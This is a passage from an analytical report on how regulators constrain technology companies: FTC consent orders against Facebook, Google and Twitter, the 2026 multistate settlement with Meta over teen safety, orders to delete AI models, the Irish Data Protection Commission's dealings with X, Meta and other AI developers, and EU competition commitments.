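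Facebook also accepted a new 20-year order, which deals mainly with how the company makes decisions. The order created a privacy committee of independent directors, whom only a supermajority of the board can dismiss. Compliance officers answer to that committee, and the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, cannot remove them. Zuckerberg and the compliance officers must each certify every quarter that the privacy programme meets the order's requirements, and they face personal civil and criminal penalties for false certification. Before launching or changing any product, Facebook must review the privacy risks and record its decisions. If an incident compromises the data of 500 or more users, Facebook must report it within 30 days of discovering it.

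A few terms affected the product directly. Facebook could no longer use phone numbers for advertising if users had supplied them for security, and it needed express consent before using facial recognition in ways that materially exceeded what it had told users. It also had to encrypt passwords and stop asking new users for the passwords to their email accounts.

The commissioners approved the settlement three to two. The three Republicans in the majority argued that the settlement should be judged by whether a court would have given them more, and they thought it would not. The penalty came to about 9 per cent of Facebook's 2018 revenue. A trial would have taken years, with no guarantee that a judge would have ordered changes to the company's board.

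Rohit Chopra, one of the two Democrats who voted against the settlement, argued that it left the cause of the violations in place. Facebook makes money by collecting data and selling targeted advertising, and the order set almost no limits on what it could collect. Chopra also objected that the deal protected Facebook and its executives from claims over violations that the FTC had never spelled out. Rebecca Slaughter, the other dissenter, doubted that $5 billion was enough to deter Facebook and would have sued both the company and Zuckerberg. Investors seem to have shared her doubt, since Facebook's share price rose when the size of the penalty leaked.

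The disagreement was partly about the purpose of a consent order. The new committee and certificates were a sensible remedy if the problem was that nobody senior at Facebook was responsible for privacy, but if Facebook knew what it was doing and found it profitable, it would mostly keep making the same decisions and document them better. Timothy Kelly, the federal judge who approved the deal in April 2020, called the alleged conduct "stunning" and questioned whether existing privacy law was adequate, but deferred to the government's judgement that the terms were reasonable.

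The order changed how Meta works internally. By early 2025 the company said that it had spent more than $8 billion on its privacy programme and employed over 3,000 people on it. That is more than the fine, and Meta is unlikely to have spent so much for show. But the figures measure effort, not how much less data Meta collects or shares. The order also requires a review of each new product, and these reviews may be becoming less thorough. In May 2025 NPR reported on internal documents in which Meta planned to let AI handle up to 90 per cent of its risk assessments. Meta can comply with the order through much quicker reviews than the FTC had in mind.

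### The attempt to tighten the order

In May 2023 the FTC alleged that Meta had broken its promises again. It said the assessor had found gaps in the privacy programme, and that Meta had misled parents about whom their children could talk to on Messenger Kids, a chat app for under-13s. The agency proposed to rewrite the order this time rather than seek a fine. Under the proposed terms, Meta could not profit from the data of anyone under 18, and could not launch new products until the assessor confirmed that the privacy programme was fully working.

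Those terms would have gone much further than anything Meta had accepted. The FTC Act lets the agency reopen its own orders when the facts, the law or the public interest require it, but the extent of that power was unclear. Alvaro Bedoya, a Democratic commissioner who voted to start the process, questioned whether the proposed limits on minors' data were closely enough connected to the original violations. Meta said the FTC was trying to unilaterally change an agreed settlement, and went to court.

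Meta's first attempts to block the proposal in court failed. In November 2023 Judge Kelly ruled that the court had no power to stop the FTC from reopening its own administrative order, and in March 2024 another judge refused to halt the process while Meta challenged its constitutionality. But two years after making the proposal, the FTC had not adopted any of it, and President Trump had dismissed the agency's Democratic commissioners.

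### Google and Twitter

Google and Twitter also broke their first orders, according to the FTC. Google signed its order in 2011 over Buzz, a social network that had exposed some Gmail users' contacts. Twitter's order, from the same year, followed security failures that let hackers take over accounts.

| | Google | Twitter | Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| First order final | October 2011 | March 2011 | August 2012 |
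| Alleged breach | 2011 to 2012 | May 2013 to September 2019 | Late 2012 to at least June 2018 |
| Penalty | $22.5 million in 2012 | $150 million in 2022 | $5 billion in 2019 |
| Share of a year's revenue | About 0.06 per cent | About 3 per cent | About 9 per cent |

Google used advertising cookies to track users of Apple's Safari browser after telling them it would not. It stopped in February 2012, after a researcher exposed the practice but months before the FTC fined it. The fine was the largest the agency had ever obtained for violation of an order, but it equaled only about five hours of Google's revenue. The FTC did not charge Google with violating the order again in the following decade, which could mean that Google had become more careful or that further violations went undetected.

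Twitter had asked users for phone numbers and email addresses to protect their accounts, and let advertisers use them to target ads. It too had stopped the practice well before the penalty. The $150 million penalty was roughly a dollar for each of the 140 million users affected.

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, five months after it had accepted a stricter order, and dismissed about half of the staff. The executives in charge of privacy, security and compliance resigned within two weeks. That December, Musk told employees to give several outside journalists full access to the company's systems. Longstanding security staff worried that this would violate the order, so they had employees look things up for the journalists instead. Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, described the episode in a 2024 letter to Congress and credited the staff with protecting users' private information. The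 order probably did change what the company did, within days and against its owner's wishes, because people inside the company knew the terms and were prepared to act on them. Musk's company, by then called X, asked a court in 2023 to end or loosen the order, and the court refused.

These three cases show that large companies could sign an order and still commit a further breach within about two years, and that the FTC could take most of a decade to respond. The cases are well known because the companies broke their orders, so they can't show how often orders fail.

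### The states' settlement with Meta

Under most state consumer protection laws, state attorneys general can seek civil penalties for a first violation, up to $2,500 per violation in California. In October 2023 a large group of states sued Meta, alleging that it had designed Instagram and Facebook to make children use them compulsively, misled the public about the harm, and collected data from children under 13 in breach of COPPA. The four states that took the case to trial sought roughly $200 billion, according to *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (Calvert, 2026).

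Meta had already failed to have the case thrown out. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, sent the main claims to trial and ruled that, if COPPA applied, Meta had not met the law's requirements on parental notice and consent. The trial began on 18 August. Ruwitch's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) reports that Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, testified that internal studies had found harmful experiences to be far more common among young users than the company admitted in public. The day before the settlement, the states questioned the head of Instagram about a safety feature that few teenagers used.

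Meta settled on 26 August without admitting anything. According to the Daily Journal, Judge Gonzalez Rogers received the document at 6 a.m., questioned the lawyers about it, and entered the consent judgment later that day. She was worried about ways around the parental controls and about teenagers whose parents can't or won't supervise them, but did not want to prolong the case "for a tweak". Some participating states still needed judgments from their own courts before Meta would pay them.

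#### What Meta pays

The headline figures vary, and PPC Land (2026) has added up the payments in the agreement itself.

| Payment | Amount |
|---|---|
| Ten guaranteed instalments | $11.66 billion |
| States' legal costs | $0.08 billion |
| Earlier claims over data shared with third parties | $0.46 billion |
| **Guaranteed total** | **$12.19 billion** |
| Ten further instalments that depend on rivals | $5.02 billion |
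| **Maximum** | **$17.21 billion** |

Officials usually give the maximum as $17.1 billion. Some reports, including AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026), give $18 billion because they add a separate deal with Texas. The $459 million for data sharing settles claims under the heading "Cambridge", so in 2026 Meta was still paying for conduct that the FTC had tried to prevent with its 2012 order.

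Spreading the payments over ten years makes them cheaper for Meta. At the 8 per cent discount rate used earlier for a developer's fine, the guaranteed instalments of $1.17 billion each are worth about $8.8 billion today. Meta's advertising revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $59.36 billion, according to PPC Land, or about $650 million a day, so each instalment costs less than two days of that revenue. It is therefore plausible that Meta cares more about the design changes than the money, since the changes could reduce the time teenagers spend on its apps for years.

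#### What Meta has to change

Users under 18 will get a default limit of two hours a day across Instagram and Facebook, and will not be able to use the apps between midnight and 6 a.m. Only a parent can relax either setting. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), Meta must also silence notifications at night and during school hours, hide like counts, remove filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, and answer 90 per cent of teenagers' reports about harmful content within six hours. Teenagers will be able to choose a feed that is not algorithmically personalised.

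The limits are looser than they sound, because messaging and videos of at least 22 minutes don't count towards the two hours. They also depend on Meta knowing who is under 18, so the agreement sets maximum error rates for age checks. Within a year, a check bought from another company may mistake no more than 3 per cent of 13- to 15-year-olds for adults, and no more than 10 per cent of 16- and 17-year-olds. If Meta builds its own check, the first-year limits are 7 and 14 per cent. These terms are unusually precise, and an outsider can test whether Meta has met them. A duty to maintain a reasonable privacy programme, like the one in Facebook's 2012 order, was much harder to check.

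Other parts of the agreement leave more to Meta's discretion. In *Time limits and a midnight cutoff* (Ortutay and Grantham-Philips, 2026), Béjar says that the agreement "allows Meta to define harm" and that a two-hour limit does nothing about what teenagers see during those two hours. An independent auditor will work with a committee of six attorneys general to monitor compliance. Swift (2026) calls this the settlement's key enforcement pillar. JURIST notes that only the participating governments can enforce the agreement. Parents therefore cannot sue over a broken term, but they can still bring their own claims for harm.

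#### The payment that depends on rivals

Meta owes the last $5 billion only if its competitors accept similar terms. TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat would all have to adopt comparable time limits, night blocks and age checks, whether through a settlement, a new law or a voluntary scheme with an outside audit. The very profitable companies would also have to owe the states money, which Calvert puts at about $5.3 billion each for Google and TikTok. If the rivals adopt the limits, Meta's own terms tighten to a daily limit of one hour per app and a night block from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m.

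A reasonable argument for this is that a company that restricts teenagers on its own may send them to another app. Researchers interviewed for *TikTok, YouTube, Snapchat need to sign on to teen-use deal by Meta* (Spangler, 2026) said the settlement would work only if the other platforms joined. A frontier developer that delays a model for safety testing faces much the same problem.

But the arrangement also gives public officials a financial reason to impose one company's terms on its competitors. Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, calls it a bounty and reports finding no precedent for it. A month later TikTok made a similar deal with Alabama, settling for $116.2 million and agreeing to pay the state another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general also settle. Alabama therefore has a financial interest in other states accepting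 TikTok's offer, even if they could have negotiated a better one. Gonzalez Rogers doubted that Meta's rivals would ever meet the conditions, since they were not parties to the case.

The promised daily limit and night block last for five years, and continue for the full ten only if the rivals join.

#### What has changed so far

By early December 2026 the settlement had led to payments but had not yet required any of its main changes to the apps. The agreement took effect on 27 August, and PPC Land calculates the deadlines from that date.

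| Deadline | What is due |
|---|---|
| 26 September 2026 | First guaranteed payment |
| Late December 2026 | Reminders to take a break after 60 and 90 minutes; the option of a feed without personalisation |
| Late February 2027 | Most other product changes, including better detection of under-13s |
| Late August 2027 | Age checks for all users in the participating states |
| Late August 2028 | A model that looks for under-13s, run on every account |

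Meta has said the new safeguards will apply only in the United States, which suggests it is making the changes because of the settlement.

It is unclear whether the features will work. Instagram already reminded teenagers to take a break, but they could swipe the message away. Yaël Eisenstat of the Cybersafety Research Center told Fortune (2026) that it was too early to judge the new measures. The centre had recently audited dozens of safety tools from Meta and other companies and found that most fell short.

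New Mexico sued Meta separately, and earlier in August a court there ordered changes to Facebook and Instagram and nearly $1 billion in financial relief. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute, that order covers AI chatbot features, which the multistate settlement leaves out. Meta is investing heavily in this area. But Swift reports that the New Mexico order has no independent auditor. The other states negotiated for one in their settlement.

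### Orders to delete an AI model

The FTC has applied consent orders directly to AI since 2021. Its most distinctive remedy is to make a company delete a model that it trained on unlawfully obtained data.

Everalbum, a photo storage app, told users that it wouldn't apply facial recognition to their pictures unless they turned it on, but most users had it on by default and couldn't turn it off. The company used some of their photos to train facial recognition technology, which it sold to businesses. A 2021 order required it to delete the models as well as the photos. It paid no fine because this was a first offence under Section 5.

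In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, settled claims that its weight-loss app for children had collected data without parents' consent. It paid $1.5 million, which the FTC could demand because COPPA applied, and had to destroy any algorithms it had built with the data. The 2023 case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid was about harm from using a facial recognition system, which had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, more often in mainly Black and Asian neighbourhoods. Employees had followed, searched or publicly accused some of them. The company agreed not to use facial recognition for surveillance for five years, and to delete the images it had collected and any models derived from them.

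A fine lets a company keep what it gained by breaking the law. If unlawfully collected data helps a developer build a model worth $500 million, a $50 million fine takes only a tenth of that value. Deletion removes the model whatever it is worth, so the regulator doesn't have to estimate its value or prove how much users lost. Deletion also works against a company with no cash, and the FTC could obtain it against Everalbum when it could not obtain a fine. In the deterrence formula, deletion reduces the gain from an offence instead of adding to its cost as a fine does.

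Deleting a model can't take back the profits a company has already made with it, or the experience its engineers gained building it. A developer that has the data it needs from lawful sources can also train a replacement. Outsiders would struggle to confirm that no copy survives, or that the company has not used the old model's outputs to train a new one.

The three models were narrow and fairly cheap. A frontier model learns from trillions of words. Only a tiny part of that text may be unlawful, but nobody can reliably remove its influence without retraining the model. Ordering the model's deletion could therefore destroy an asset worth billions over a violation that did modest harm, and interrupt service to millions of customers. As with an order to withdraw a model, the developer may doubt that a regulator would go that far. The threat is probably most believable before many people depend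 on the model.

### Rytr and the limits of a 20-year order

Rytr sold an AI writing assistant with a feature that produced customer reviews from a few words of instruction. In 2024 the FTC alleged that the reviews contained details with no basis in what the user had typed, and that some subscribers had generated thousands of them. Rytr agreed to stop offering any service for writing reviews or testimonials. The FTC approved the final order in December 2024 by three votes to two.

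The two dissenters, both Republicans, objected that the FTC hadn't shown that anyone had posted a fake review written with Rytr. They argued that a tool with lawful uses doesn't become illegal because a customer might use it to lie. The majority thought that a product which invents details for reviews has little honest use. The same dispute arises over almost every general-purpose model, since developers can rarely prevent all misuse.

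The dissenters' view later prevailed. In July 2025 the Trump administration, in its AI Action Plan, told the FTC to review its past orders and set aside any that unduly burdened AI innovation. On 22 December 2025 the FTC, by then under Republican control, reopened and cancelled the Rytr order, which had been in force for one year of its intended 20. The agency said that the original complaint had not met the legal requirements for a violation.

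The FTC can therefore loosen an order much faster than it can tighten one. Rytr had no reason to object to losing its restrictions, whereas Meta fought the proposal to add more. A consent judgment is harder to undo because a judge has to agree, and because 51 attorneys general from both parties are less likely to change their minds together than a commission whose majority depends on one president.

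The agency has continued to bring AI cases, mostly against companies that exaggerate what their products can do. In 2025 it finalised an order against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98 per cent accurate, although the detector was only 53 per cent accurate in a test. That September it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, to explain how they test and monitor chatbots that act as companions to children. It did not accuse any of them of breaking the law.

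Since May 2026, the Take It Down Act has required platforms that host users' content to remove intimate images posted without the subject's consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. The FTC can seek civil penalties the first time a platform fails to do so, without first obtaining an order against it, as it often must for other AI harms.

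## Irish data protection: requests, court undertakings and fines

The GDPR, the EU's privacy law, lets regulators fine a company for its first offence, which the FTC usually can't do. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) decides on these fines for many of the largest technology companies. It had 295 staff at the end of 2025 and a budget of about €29 million for that year.

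Ireland has this job because the companies put their European headquarters there. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company that handles personal data across the EU answers mainly to the authority in the country of its main European establishment. The DPC is therefore the lead authority for Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and X, among others. Its decisions about them cover users throughout the European Economic Area (EEA), which is the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. In a cross-border case, the DPC must send its draft decision to the other national authorities. If one of them raises a reasoned objection and the DPC won't amend the draft to meet it, the European Data Protection Board, on which the national authorities sit, settles the dispute.

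### Supervision, urgent applications and inquiries

The Data Protection Commission (DPC) deals with technology companies mostly through supervision. A company describes a planned product and hands over its risk assessment, and the DPC asks questions and recommends changes before the launch. The DPC's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) calls this voluntary process a "quasi-regulatory sandbox". The DPC had 352 supervision engagements directly related to technology companies in 2025 and started 57 per cent of them itself, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

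Supervision produces an informal agreement at most. The DPC stresses that it has neither approved the AI training plans it has reviewed nor found them lawful, so it can still open a case later.

In an emergency, the DPC can apply to the High Court under section 134 of Ireland's Data Protection Act 2018, as it did against X. It can do this before deciding whether the company broke the law.

A formal inquiry decides whether a company has broken data protection law. The Data Protection Commission (DPC) gathers evidence, shows the company its provisional findings, consults other European data protection authorities if the case crosses borders, and issues a decision. It can reprimand the company, order it to change how it handles data, and fine it.

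### X's undertaking on Grok

X began using Europeans' public posts to train Grok on 7 May 2024. It maintained that users could object from the start, by making their accounts private or contacting the company. In mid-July it added a dedicated opt-out setting, but some users did not get it immediately because of what X called "a technical mistake". The DPC had meanwhile been corresponding with X at length. It later told the High Court that X had refused to stop using the posts or to delay the next version of Grok, which was due in August.

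The DPC took X to court on 8 August. It had never used section 134 before, and according to the Data Protection Commission's *The DPC welcomes X’s agreement to suspend its processing of personal data* (2024), no other lead authority had taken such action either. X's barrister asked for time to prepare a defence and argued that the "draconian" orders could leave the company unable to run its platform in Europe. Echo Live's *Twitter agrees to temporarily stop processing European user data* reports that Ms Justice Leonie Reynolds was reluctant to adjourn because the opt-out had come late, and said she would first need "a certain form of undertaking". X gave one that day and told her the processing would stop at 10.30 the next morning.

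The first undertaking ran only until the case returned to court. On 4 September X replaced it with a permanent one. X's counsel said the company had already deleted the data, and the judge struck out the case with the DPC's consent. X paid no fine and continued to deny breaking the law.

This is unusually good evidence that a tool changed what a company did. X had refused the same regulator's request to stop, and had kept training even though it had faced a possible GDPR fine since May. It stopped within a day of facing a judge.

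However, the undertaking covered only personal data in the public posts of EU and EEA users that X processed between 7 May and 1 August 2024 to train Grok. The dates refer to when X processed a post, so the undertaking would cover a 2019 post used in June 2024 but not one first used that September. The period seems to match the weeks before every user had the opt-out setting, a gap that had troubled the judge. The undertaking did not prevent X from training on other posts after 1 August.

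It also did not require X to delete or retrain any model that had already learned from the posts, although X agreed to delete the posts themselves. The FTC, by contrast, had required Everalbum to delete models trained on its users' data. Judge Reynolds had remarked in August that X seemed to be using the posts to train an early version of Grok. X told the court that it had used less than 0.001 per cent of European users' public posts. If that is right, the posts may have made little difference to Grok, and X gave up very little by deleting them.

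According to The Irish Times' *High Court dispute between X and data regulator is resolved*, the DPC had originally asked for much more, an order that could have stopped X from using personal data to develop any of its AI systems. The outcome resembles Polo and Rey's model, in which the company offers the least that the authority will accept. But the DPC was relying on a power that no court had tested, and it might have obtained nothing.

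Because the case ended early, no court ruled on whether a company may train AI on public posts without consent. On the day the case ended, the DPC asked the European Data Protection Board for an opinion on the underlying questions. The board replied in December 2024 with general criteria for authorities to apply to each case.

In April 2025 the Data Protection Commission (DPC) opened a formal inquiry into X's use of public posts to train Grok, separate from the later dispute over sexualised images that Grok generated. The DPC is examining whether the processing was lawful, whether its purpose was compatible with the one X had collected the posts for, and whether X told users enough. At the end of 2025, almost 20 months after the training began, the DPC was still gathering information. The undertaking had stopped the disputed processing about three months after it began, but only an inquiry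 could establish whether X had been allowed to do it.

### Grok Bot and private messages

The DPC challenged X again in November 2026 over Grok Bot, an AI agent. X had been training models on information about other people that the agent gathered while working for its users. Someone who emails a friend may not know that the friend's agent reads the message, and so has no chance to opt out. EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026), which relays reporting by POLITICO, reports that the DPC asked X to stop and that X confirmed it had suspended this use of the data.

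So X did on request what it had refused to do in 2024. It may have learned from the first case that the DPC was willing to go to court. It may also have valued this data less, or feared a worse public reaction over private information than over public posts. The pause is weaker than the 2024 undertaking in that X made no promise to a judge.

On 4 December 2026, the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) announced that several other companies had also planned to train models on data that their agents or similar tools extracted from private messages, but had committed not to. The DPC considers such training a breach of the GDPR. It also obtained commitments from several companies not to train on especially sensitive data, such as health records, though talks on this continue.

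If the companies keep their commitments, this may be the most valuable result of the DPC's AI supervision so far, since it came before the training and protects people who never used the product. But the DPC did not name the companies or publish the commitments, so users and rivals can't tell who promised what. The DPC would have to detect a breach largely on its own.

### Meta AI's pause and launch

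In 2024 a request from the DPC had already been enough to get Meta to delay AI training. That spring Meta told European users of Facebook and Instagram that it would train its AI models on adults' public posts. It relied on "legitimate interests", a ground in the GDPR that allows a company to use personal data without consent if it has a legitimate purpose, needs the data for that purpose, and people's rights do not outweigh it. In early June the privacy campaign group noyb filed complaints in 11 countries. The DPC asked Meta to wait, and Meta agreed later that month, before the training had started.

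Meta launched its AI assistant in the EU in March 2025 without having trained it on those posts. It began training on them in late May, about 11 months later than planned. The Data Protection Commission lists what Meta had changed by then:

- It notified all users in both 2024 and 2025, gave them longer to respond, and told them how to make all their past posts private.
- It made the objection form easier to use and ensured that it worked inside the apps and in every European country.
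- It updated its measures for removing identifying details, filtering the training data and filtering what the model produces.

The DPC also required Meta to report on how well these safeguards work once it has completed a training run with European data.

Noyb considered this too little and in May 2025 sent Meta a formal demand to stop, arguing that the company needed people's consent in advance and could not leave it to them to object. Under Meta's plan, the posts of anyone who missed or did not understand the notice went into the training data. A German consumer association made similar arguments to a court in Cologne, which refused that month to block the training. The ruling was preliminary, but it suggests that the DPC could not have been sure of winning if it had demanded consent.

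Both views are consistent with what happened. Meta delayed a major project for most of a year at the DPC's request, and objecting became easier. The updated filters may also have changed what the model learned. But Meta kept the central feature of its plan, to use adults' public posts unless they objected.

It is harder to explain why Meta paused when asked and X, two months later, did not. Ireland had fined Meta €1.2 billion in 2023 for sending Europeans' data to the United States, while its best-known fine on X, then called Twitter, was €450,000. Large fines may make a regulator's requests more persuasive, even if the company is still contesting the fines in court. But Meta also had less to undo because it had not started training, and the two companies differ in too many other ways for one comparison to show whether the fines made a difference.

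### The DPC's account of its own supervision

In September 2026 Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) published a study of how it had supervised AI between 2021 and 2025. In that period it dealt with companies about roughly 180 AI products and services, and most of these engagements led to recommendations (Data Protection Commission, 2026). The work has grown with generative AI. According to Cathal Ryan, a deputy commissioner, AI accounts for a quarter of the DPC's engagement with companies, and generative AI accounts for 79 per cent of that quarter (Linkomies, *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*).

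The most common problem was that companies did not properly explain what they were doing with people's data. Transparency was involved in 72 per cent of the supervision team's decisions (Woollacott, 2026, *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*). Some companies thought they had good reasons to say little, for example because a fraudster who learns how a detection system works may be able to evade it. The DPC's position is that companies must inform people before processing their data, and that explaining afterwards does not make up for failing to do so. Its other main concern was whether companies could rely on legitimate interests to train their models.

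The DPC's annual report gives more detail about particular products in 2025.

| Company and product | Told the DPC | Started in the EU | What the company changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn, training of its own generative models | March 2025 | Planned for November 2025 | Used less data, from a shorter period; improved the exclusion of under-18s; filtered out some sensitive pages and groups; gave clearer notices |
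| OpenAI, ChatGPT Agent | February 2025 | July 2025 | Rewrote its safety and privacy help page; added notices telling users to watch what the agent does |
| Meta, facial recognition to catch scam adverts that misuse celebrities' faces | September 2024 | March 2025 | Explained more clearly which photos it processes and how long it keeps the results |
| Etsy, customer service chatbot | March 2025 | September 2025 | Linked to an explanation in the chat; stated how long it keeps transcripts |

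LinkedIn's changes were the most substantial because they affected the data that went into its models, while the other three companies mostly changed what they told people. LinkedIn members who never read the new notice still benefit from a smaller dataset and from filters that keep out content such as trade union discussions.

The OpenAI case is the closest to governments' concerns about frontier developers. ChatGPT Agent carries out tasks such as comparing flight prices and booking restaurants, and OpenAI trained it to ask the user before it takes a significant step. The DPC asked for a technical demonstration so that it could see the safeguards itself, which is more than many regulators have asked of an AI developer. But the changes it lists afterwards are all to notices and help pages. The safeguards may already have been adequate. The DPC may also have had little basis for asking OpenAI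 to change how the agent behaves, because data protection law is about personal information.

In 2025 the Data Protection Commission (DPC) entered its AI supervision for an international privacy award, so it had reason to present its work well. Its *GPA Global Privacy and Data Protection Awards 2025 Entry Form* (2025) reports 97 recommendations to companies including Google, Apple, OpenAI and Microsoft, but not how many the companies followed. The form also mentions "obtaining court orders to cease processing relating to AI". This seems to refer to the X case, which ended with a promise from X and no order.

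A company's first proposal is also a poor guide to what it would have launched without the DPC. If LinkedIn expected to make concessions, it had an incentive to ask for more data than it needed. Some of the clearer notices might have appeared anyway, since companies usually revise help pages before a launch. The best evidence of influence is therefore a delay or reversal that went against the company's interests, such as Meta's pause and the abandoned plans to use private messages.

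*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a 2026 study from the Centre for the Governance of AI, examined 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Figueiredo (2026) reports for the news service MLex that 11 per cent of them came late to the EU or never arrived, compared with 7 per cent in the UK. Most of the delays that the researchers traced to regulation were due to the GDPR, and they found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any.

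That supports the DPC's claim to have some effect on frontier developers, since it is the lead authority for several of them. It also means that at least 89 per cent of the releases reached the EU without a delay. The gap between the EU and the UK does not isolate the effect of the GDPR, because the UK kept a very similar law after leaving the EU. A delay is a drawback in itself, and it helps users only if the company does something useful with the time, as LinkedIn did when it cut back its training data.

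### Why companies have paid so little

By September 2026 the DPC had imposed about €4.5 billion in fines, but companies had paid barely €20 million, less than 0.5 per cent, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). The DPC has no financial stake in collecting the rest, since the money goes to the Irish state.

The main reason is that a court must confirm each fine, which takes time even if nobody objects. In June 2025 the DPC fined a public education body in Dublin €125,000 over a security breach dating from 2018. The body accepted the findings and did not oppose the fine, but a court did not confirm it until December.

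A company that appeals can postpone payment for years. The DPC fined LinkedIn €310 million in October 2024 for how it analysed users' behaviour and targeted advertising at them. LinkedIn appealed within four weeks. In December 2025, the High Court spent three days on preliminary questions, including how far a judge may re-examine the DPC's decision and whether a company may introduce evidence it never showed the DPC. By the end of that year, the court had not ruled on those questions or on whether LinkedIn had broken the law.

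Part of this delay arises because the law is new. The courts first have to decide what kind of appeal the statute allows, and later cases should go faster once they have. But companies also have an incentive to add to the delay. Meta asked to put one of its appeals on hold until an EU court had decided a different case about WhatsApp. The High Court agreed, and the DPC had to go to the Court of Appeal to get the case moving again, which it did in May 2025. That December, in a dispute over one user's request for data, Meta went to court to challenge findings that were still provisional.

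Courts may reduce or cancel some of the fines that make up the €4.5 billion, as a Luxembourg court did with Amazon's, so the total is not simply money that companies refuse to pay. An unpaid fine also has some effect, because the company has to plan for the chance of losing and other companies see the decision. But delay makes a fine cheaper for the company, because of the discounting described earlier, and the company can often carry on as before in the meantime.

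### Whether the fines changed what companies did

A regulator can limit that last problem by attaching an order to the fine, as the DPC tried with TikTok. In April 2025 it fined the company €530 million, mainly because staff in China could access European users' data remotely and TikTok had not shown that the data had protection equivalent to the EU's. It also ordered TikTok to comply within six months or suspend the data transfers to China.

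TikTok appealed and asked the High Court to freeze the order. It argued that complying would force it to relocate thousands of staff and spend billions of dollars, and that it could not reverse those steps if it later won. In November 2025 the court agreed to suspend the order until the appeal, provided that TikTok told its European users more about the transfers and undertook to do what it reasonably could to get the appeal heard soon. The DPC challenged the suspension, and in December the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case.

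At the end of 2025, TikTok had neither paid the fine nor had to stop the transfers. The DPC's decision had led only to some extra information for users, which TikTok had to provide under a condition set by the judge. A frontier developer could easily make the argument that persuaded the court, because an order to withdraw or retrain a model would also be expensive and hard to reverse. A court might well suspend such an order during an appeal. X's undertaking avoided this difficulty because X had consented to it and had nothing to appeal.

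The TikTok case also showed a weakness of formal inquiries, their heavy reliance on what the company tells investigators. TikTok had maintained throughout that it did not store European users' data in China. In April 2025 it told the DPC that some of the data had been on Chinese servers, and that it had discovered this in February. The DPC opened a second inquiry in July and inspected TikTok's offices in November.

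The DPC found that TikTok had failed to inform users properly about the transfers from July 2020 to December 2022, so that breach ended more than two years before the fine. Instagram and TikTok also introduced private-by-default accounts for younger teenagers in 2021, before the DPC fined them over children's data in 2022 and 2023 respectively. GRC Report's *Irish DPC Report Shows Continued AI Scrutiny, Record Fines, & Public Concern* credits follow-up by the DPC with leading both companies to make children's accounts private by default. That follow-up may have extended or secured the change, but the fines can't have started it.

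A company that changes its practices before it is fined may still be responding to the threat of a fine. The DPC is more lenient with organisations that fix problems early. It substantially reduced the Dublin education body's fine because the body had accepted responsibility and started fixing its security before being ordered to. When it fined the University of Limerick €98,000 in December 2025, it decided no order was necessary because the university had already taken significant steps to correct the faults. A company that knows this has good reason to make changes during the inquiry, and if it does, the final decision will appear to have had no effect.

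The same uncertainty surrounds the €403 million fine that the DPC imposed on Google in September 2026 over conduct that people had been complaining about since 2018. If Google changed its conduct during those eight years, it did so before it knew the amount of the fine, perhaps because of the inquiry or for commercial reasons. If it didn't, it benefited from the conduct for most of a decade, and it may not have to pay the fine for several more years.

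## Competition law: binding commitments against infringement decisions

Ireland's regulator uses separate procedures to obtain a promise and to impose a fine, but in EU competition law the European Commission can end the same case either way. Under Regulation 1/2003, in force since May 2004, it can rule that a company broke the law (Article 7) or accept the company's binding commitments to change its conduct (Article 9). The Commission has used both kinds of decision against Microsoft over similar conduct, and it prosecuted Google after trying to settle, so competition law allows a closer comparison of the two tools than most fields do.

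### What Articles 7 and 9 require

Most of the Commission's cases against technology companies concern abuse of a dominant position, in which a company uses its hold on one market to shut out rivals there or in another. Under Article 7, the Commission sends the company a statement of objections, hears its defence and decides whether it broke the law. If it did, the Commission can order it to stop, require specific changes in conduct and fine it up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover in the preceding business year. The Commission can make the company sell part of its business only if no change in conduct would work as well, or if an equally effective change would burden the company more. Investigations last five years on average, according to Paul, Weiss' *The European Commission Focuses on Speed and Efficiency* (2025).

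Article 9 contains the procedure for commitment decisions described earlier. Practitioners call its comment period a market test, and the company often improves its offer after rivals and customers point out gaps.

| | Article 7: infringement decision | Article 9: commitment decision |
|---|---|---|
| What the Commission must show | That the company broke the law | That it has preliminary concerns |
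| Who designs the remedy | The Commission, which may leave the details to the company | The company, after comments from rivals |
| Immediate fine | Up to 10 per cent of turnover | None |
| Review by the courts | Thorough | Light |
| Victims who sue for compensation | Can rely on the Commission's finding | Must prove the infringement themselves |
| If the company doesn't comply | Daily charges, and a further fine if the infringement continues | A fine of up to 10 per cent of turnover, daily charges or a reopened case |

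A broken commitment can therefore cost a company as much as the original offence would have.

### Alrosa and the Commission's freedom to accept offers

The precedent for light judicial review of commitments comes from a dispute over diamonds. De Beers, the world's largest producer of rough diamonds, had agreed to buy a large share of the output of its Russian rival, Alrosa, and the Commission worried that this strengthened De Beers's hold on the market. The two companies jointly offered to reduce the sales to $275 million a year by 2010. After critical comments in the market test, De Beers alone offered to stop buying from Alrosa altogether from 2009, and the Commission made that offer binding in 2006.

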